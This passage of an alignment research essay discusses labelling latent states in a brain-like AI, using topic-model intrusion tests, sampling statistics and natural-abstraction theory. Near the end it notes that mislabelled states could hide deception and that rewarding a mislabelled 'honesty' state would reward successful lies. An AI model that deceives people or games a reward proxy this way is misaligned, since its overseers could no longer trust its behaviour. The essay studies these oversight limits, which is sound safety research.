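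LDA ignores word order, but changing the order of a video's frames can turn picking up a cup into putting it down. A state may also depend on what higher levels represent. When someone reaches for a cup, the next prediction depends on whether they are having a drink or clearing the table. These situations could look the same in a two-second clip, while a two-minute clip would contain many other things that judges might name by mistake. An intruder test would therefore need clips of several lengths, and intruders that match the other clips at the critical moment but differ in context. Researchers also can't assume that a state peaks when the event it represents occurs. In Tjitrahardja's study, the timing of a feature's peak correlated at most 0.15 with the timing of the marked change.

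The number of states is a separate problem. An analyst can read the word lists of 100 topics in an afternoon, but Byrnes expects the world model of a brain-like AI to have millions of entries. If three people each did ten intruder items per state, at 30 seconds an item, one state would take 15 minutes and a million states would take 250,000 hours, or 125 years of full-time work for one person. Checking for overlap is even less practical, because 100 topics form 4,950 pairs but a million states form about 500 billion, so people could compare only the most similar ones. Language models could do most of this work, as AI agents already do when they describe neurons. That weakens Byrnes's objection about numbers, but it means relying on one model to check another's labels.

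A topic model also stays the same until someone fits it again, whereas a brain-like system would keep learning as it runs. If 1 percent of its states changed enough each month to need new labels, about 11 percent of the original labels would be out of date after a year. Byrnes asks whether developers would have to keep pausing the system to reanalyze it, and warns that less careful competitors would overtake them if they did. Developers could avoid the pauses by testing a copy while the original keeps running, but the labels would describe the system as it was when they copied it.

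### A procedure adapted from the topic tests

The following procedure is extrapolated from the tests of topics and features. Nobody has tried it on a brain-like system, and it may fail for reasons that did not arise in those tests. Researchers would need a large set of recorded situations, a log of which states were active in each, and a copy of the system with learning switched off.

1. Situation intrusion: Judges see five recordings. The state is about equally active in four and inactive in the fifth, which has a similar setting, similar objects and similar sounds. Judges look for the fifth. If they usually fail, the state stays unnamed for now.
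2. State intrusion: This is topic intrusion with a situation in place of a document. Judges see a new recording and four states, each represented by several examples. Three of the states were strongly active in the new recording, and judges look for the one that was not. The score is the share of correct answers.
3. Label test: Two people independently write a label after studying recordings with both strong and weak activity. New judges see only a label and predict whether the state is active in fresh recordings. Some of these should be situations that fit the label, chosen without looking at the state's activity, because they can reveal what the state misses. In a version of label intrusion, judges see a recording with four labels and pick out the one that belongs to an inactive state.
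4. Distinctness test: Judges see recordings that come either from one state or from the state and its closest neighbor, and say whether they show one thing or two. This is the word-mixing test with situations.
5. Repetition: After the system has learned more, the researchers replay the old recordings, add new ones, and repeat the tests for states whose activity has changed.

In an invented example, one state in a household robot's world model is most active in recordings of people holding out a cup, a plate, a book and a phone. A researcher labels the state "handing something over". Judges find 90 percent of intruders such as a recording of someone holding a cup while talking. The recordings with weaker activity show a glass near the edge of a table, a child losing hold of a balloon, a picture hanging from a loose nail, and a bag with a torn handle. Judges still find 70 percent of the intruders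 among these recordings, although nobody in them is handing anything over.

In the state-intrusion test, the new recording shows a vase wobbling on a shelf while a dog barks. Judges accept the states for barking and living rooms and correctly reject one for rain. They also accept this state, which fits the situation even though its label doesn't.

A second researcher has written the label "something is about to lose its support". New judges use one label or the other to predict whether the state is active in each of 40 fresh recordings, half of which activate it. They get 24 right (60 percent) with the first label and 34 (85 percent) with the second. The standard errors are about 8 and 6 percentage points, so the second label is very probably better.

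The state's closest neighbor is active just after something falls. Judges can distinguish the two states using video but not still images, so the labels have to mention the timing. Six months later, after the robot has spent a lot of time in the kitchen, the state is also active when milk is about to boil over. The researchers change the label to "something is about to fall or spill".

These results still don't show how the state affects the robot's behavior. If amplifying it makes the robot reach out to catch things, that supports the label. If the robot backs away instead, "danger nearby" might be a better name.

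This example is easy because everyone has seen things fall. If a system had learned to run a chemical plant, the plant's engineers would be the best judges of many of the system's states, but some states might depend on patterns that no engineer has noticed.

### What a sample of labels can show

With a million labels, researchers might check only a random sample. Suppose they check 1,000 and find none wrong. If a share p of all the labels is wrong, the probability of this result is

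(1 − p)^1000.

For p = 0.003, this is 0.997^1000, or about 0.05. At 95 percent confidence, up to about 0.3 percent of the labels, or 3,000, may therefore still be wrong. Larger samples lower the limit in proportion:

| Labels checked, none wrong | Highest plausible share wrong | Wrong labels in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |

The table assumes that checkers recognize every wrong label. If they notice only half, the limits double. Finding no errors in a sample would also be surprising. Stammbach and colleagues found fault with about 6 percent of ChatGPT's document labels in 2023. A labeler with one twentieth of that error rate would still get 3,000 labels wrong in a million.

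The wrong labels could include the ones that matter most. Suppose 20 of the million states are critical for safety, perhaps because they represent ways of deceiving people. The chance that a random sample of 1,000 includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.999^20, or about 2 percent. So a sample with no wrong labels is good evidence that most labels are right, but almost no evidence that these 20 are.

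Researchers could check the important states separately, but they can't rely on the labels to find them, because a state that represents deceiving someone might be labeled "polite conversation". They could instead amplify or remove each state and check the labels of those that change the system's behavior most. This would probably find more of the important states than random sampling, though it could miss a state that affects behavior only in rare situations.

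### Do the states have human names?

All of these tests assume that there is a name to find. John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason to hope there is. It holds that different learners in the same world tend to arrive at the same concepts, because those concepts summarize the world efficiently. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the possible meanings before hearing the word. The paper also cites the many human concepts that researchers have found in neural networks.

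Their paper works out when one learner's concept is guaranteed to translate into another's. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Alice's latent variable Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent once Λ is known, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
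- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to determine Λ, and so is X₂.

The temperature of a gas in a closed container approximately meets both conditions. Measuring any region of the gas gives nearly the same temperature, and once we know the temperature, the details of one region give us almost no information about those of a distant one.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent is natural, anyone who knows Bob's latent can work out Alice's, as long as Bob's also satisfies mediation. X₁ and X₂ are independent given Bob's latent, so it must contain any information they share. By redundancy, Alice's latent is information they share, so Bob's latent must determine it. The converse also holds. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, because each satisfies mediation. For Bob's latent to determine Alice's in both cases, Alice's must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which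 is the redundancy condition.

The result also holds approximately. In one of their examples, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias satisfies mediation. The same side is almost always more common in both batches. Someone who has seen only the second batch has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about which side was more common in the first, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the bias has an uncertainty of at most about 0.12 bits.

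The theorem is more useful for finding human concepts in an AI than for naming everything the AI has learned. If Alice is a person and Bob is an AI, it implies that Alice's natural concepts, such as temperature, are recoverable from Bob's latent variables. For the AI's latents to be recoverable from a person's, they would have to be natural, and the person would have to predict the same observations equally well, which people would not do wherever the AI predicts better. Wentworth and Lorell also note that natural latents do not always exist, and that even when they do, the agents have to work out which words refer to which latents.

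Byrnes is less optimistic and suggests that people may never understand some entries in a brain-like world model, however much time they have. Two learners can also form different concepts because they have different goals. As *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* points out, the same environment can produce different latent states depending on whether training rewards prediction, reconstruction, planning or control. For instance, a model trained to reconstruct images may represent details that a planner can ignore.

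Wentworth also expects an AI to have concepts that people don't yet know, but thinks people could learn them, just as someone who grew up in a desert could learn what snow is. This is harder to believe of a heuristic that combines thousands of faint cues than of snow, which a teacher can point to.

Topic models give Wentworth some support. LDA assumes that the words of a document are independent given its topic proportions, which is the mediation condition. Either half of a long document is often enough to estimate the proportions, so the redundancy condition roughly holds too. If real documents fit these assumptions, different runs should find much the same topics. Steyvers and Griffiths could match most of their topics across two runs, so this seems true to a fair extent.

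But topic models also give reasons for doubt. Many neural topics changed considerably between runs, and the models that predicted best in the 2009 experiment tended to have less meaningful topics. These failures count for more than the successes, because human names should have been easier to find for topics in documents that people wrote for other people than for states in a system that learns from sights, sounds and its own actions. Topics that only insiders can read are evidence for both sides, because most people can't name them but anyone who learns the context can, as Wentworth would expect.

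Both sides may be right about different states. Similarly, Mahner and colleagues found that people could interpret most of the dimensions shared by many vision networks but few of those specific to one network. A brain-like system would probably have both kinds of states, but nobody knows in what proportion.

### The pointers problem

A state can have a good human name and still not represent what people care about. Wentworth explains why in *The Pointers Problem*. Suppose an AI tries to learn someone's values by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. One world contains a genocide that the pictures don't show. The person ranks it as highly as a similar world without the genocide, although they would strongly prefer the second if they knew. Their values concern what is really happening, which they can only infer, so a ranking based on pictures is a poor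 guide to those values.

People's values depend on latent variables in their own models of the world. These variables may have no match in an AI's model, and sometimes they have none in the world either. For example, someone who wants to honor the spirits of their ancestors cares about something that an accurate world model might not contain.

The adapted procedure has the same weakness because its judges see only recordings. One state might represent that a family is safe, and another that the family looks safe. Both would be active in nearly all the same recordings, and judges would probably accept the label "the family is safe" for either. To tell the two states apart, researchers would need situations where they know that appearance and reality differ, such as a family sleeping peacefully in a house filling with carbon monoxide.

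Errors in topic labels are usually easier to correct than errors in the names of latent states, because reading the documents can reveal them, as it did with "addiction help". A recording may not show whether someone is safe or honest, and naming states in human terms makes this problem harder to notice. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes the statistician Brian Everitt's 1984 complaint about factor analysis, an older method for finding latent variables. He objected that researchers would name a factor and then imply that it had a reality beyond the data, when "verbal ability", for example, was only shorthand for correlations between tests.

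Unlike such a factor, a state in a running AI is part of a machine and can affect what the machine does. But calling the state "honesty" doesn't make it represent what people mean by honesty. If it instead represents whether people believe the system, programmers who reward the system for activating it will reward successful lies as well as the truth.
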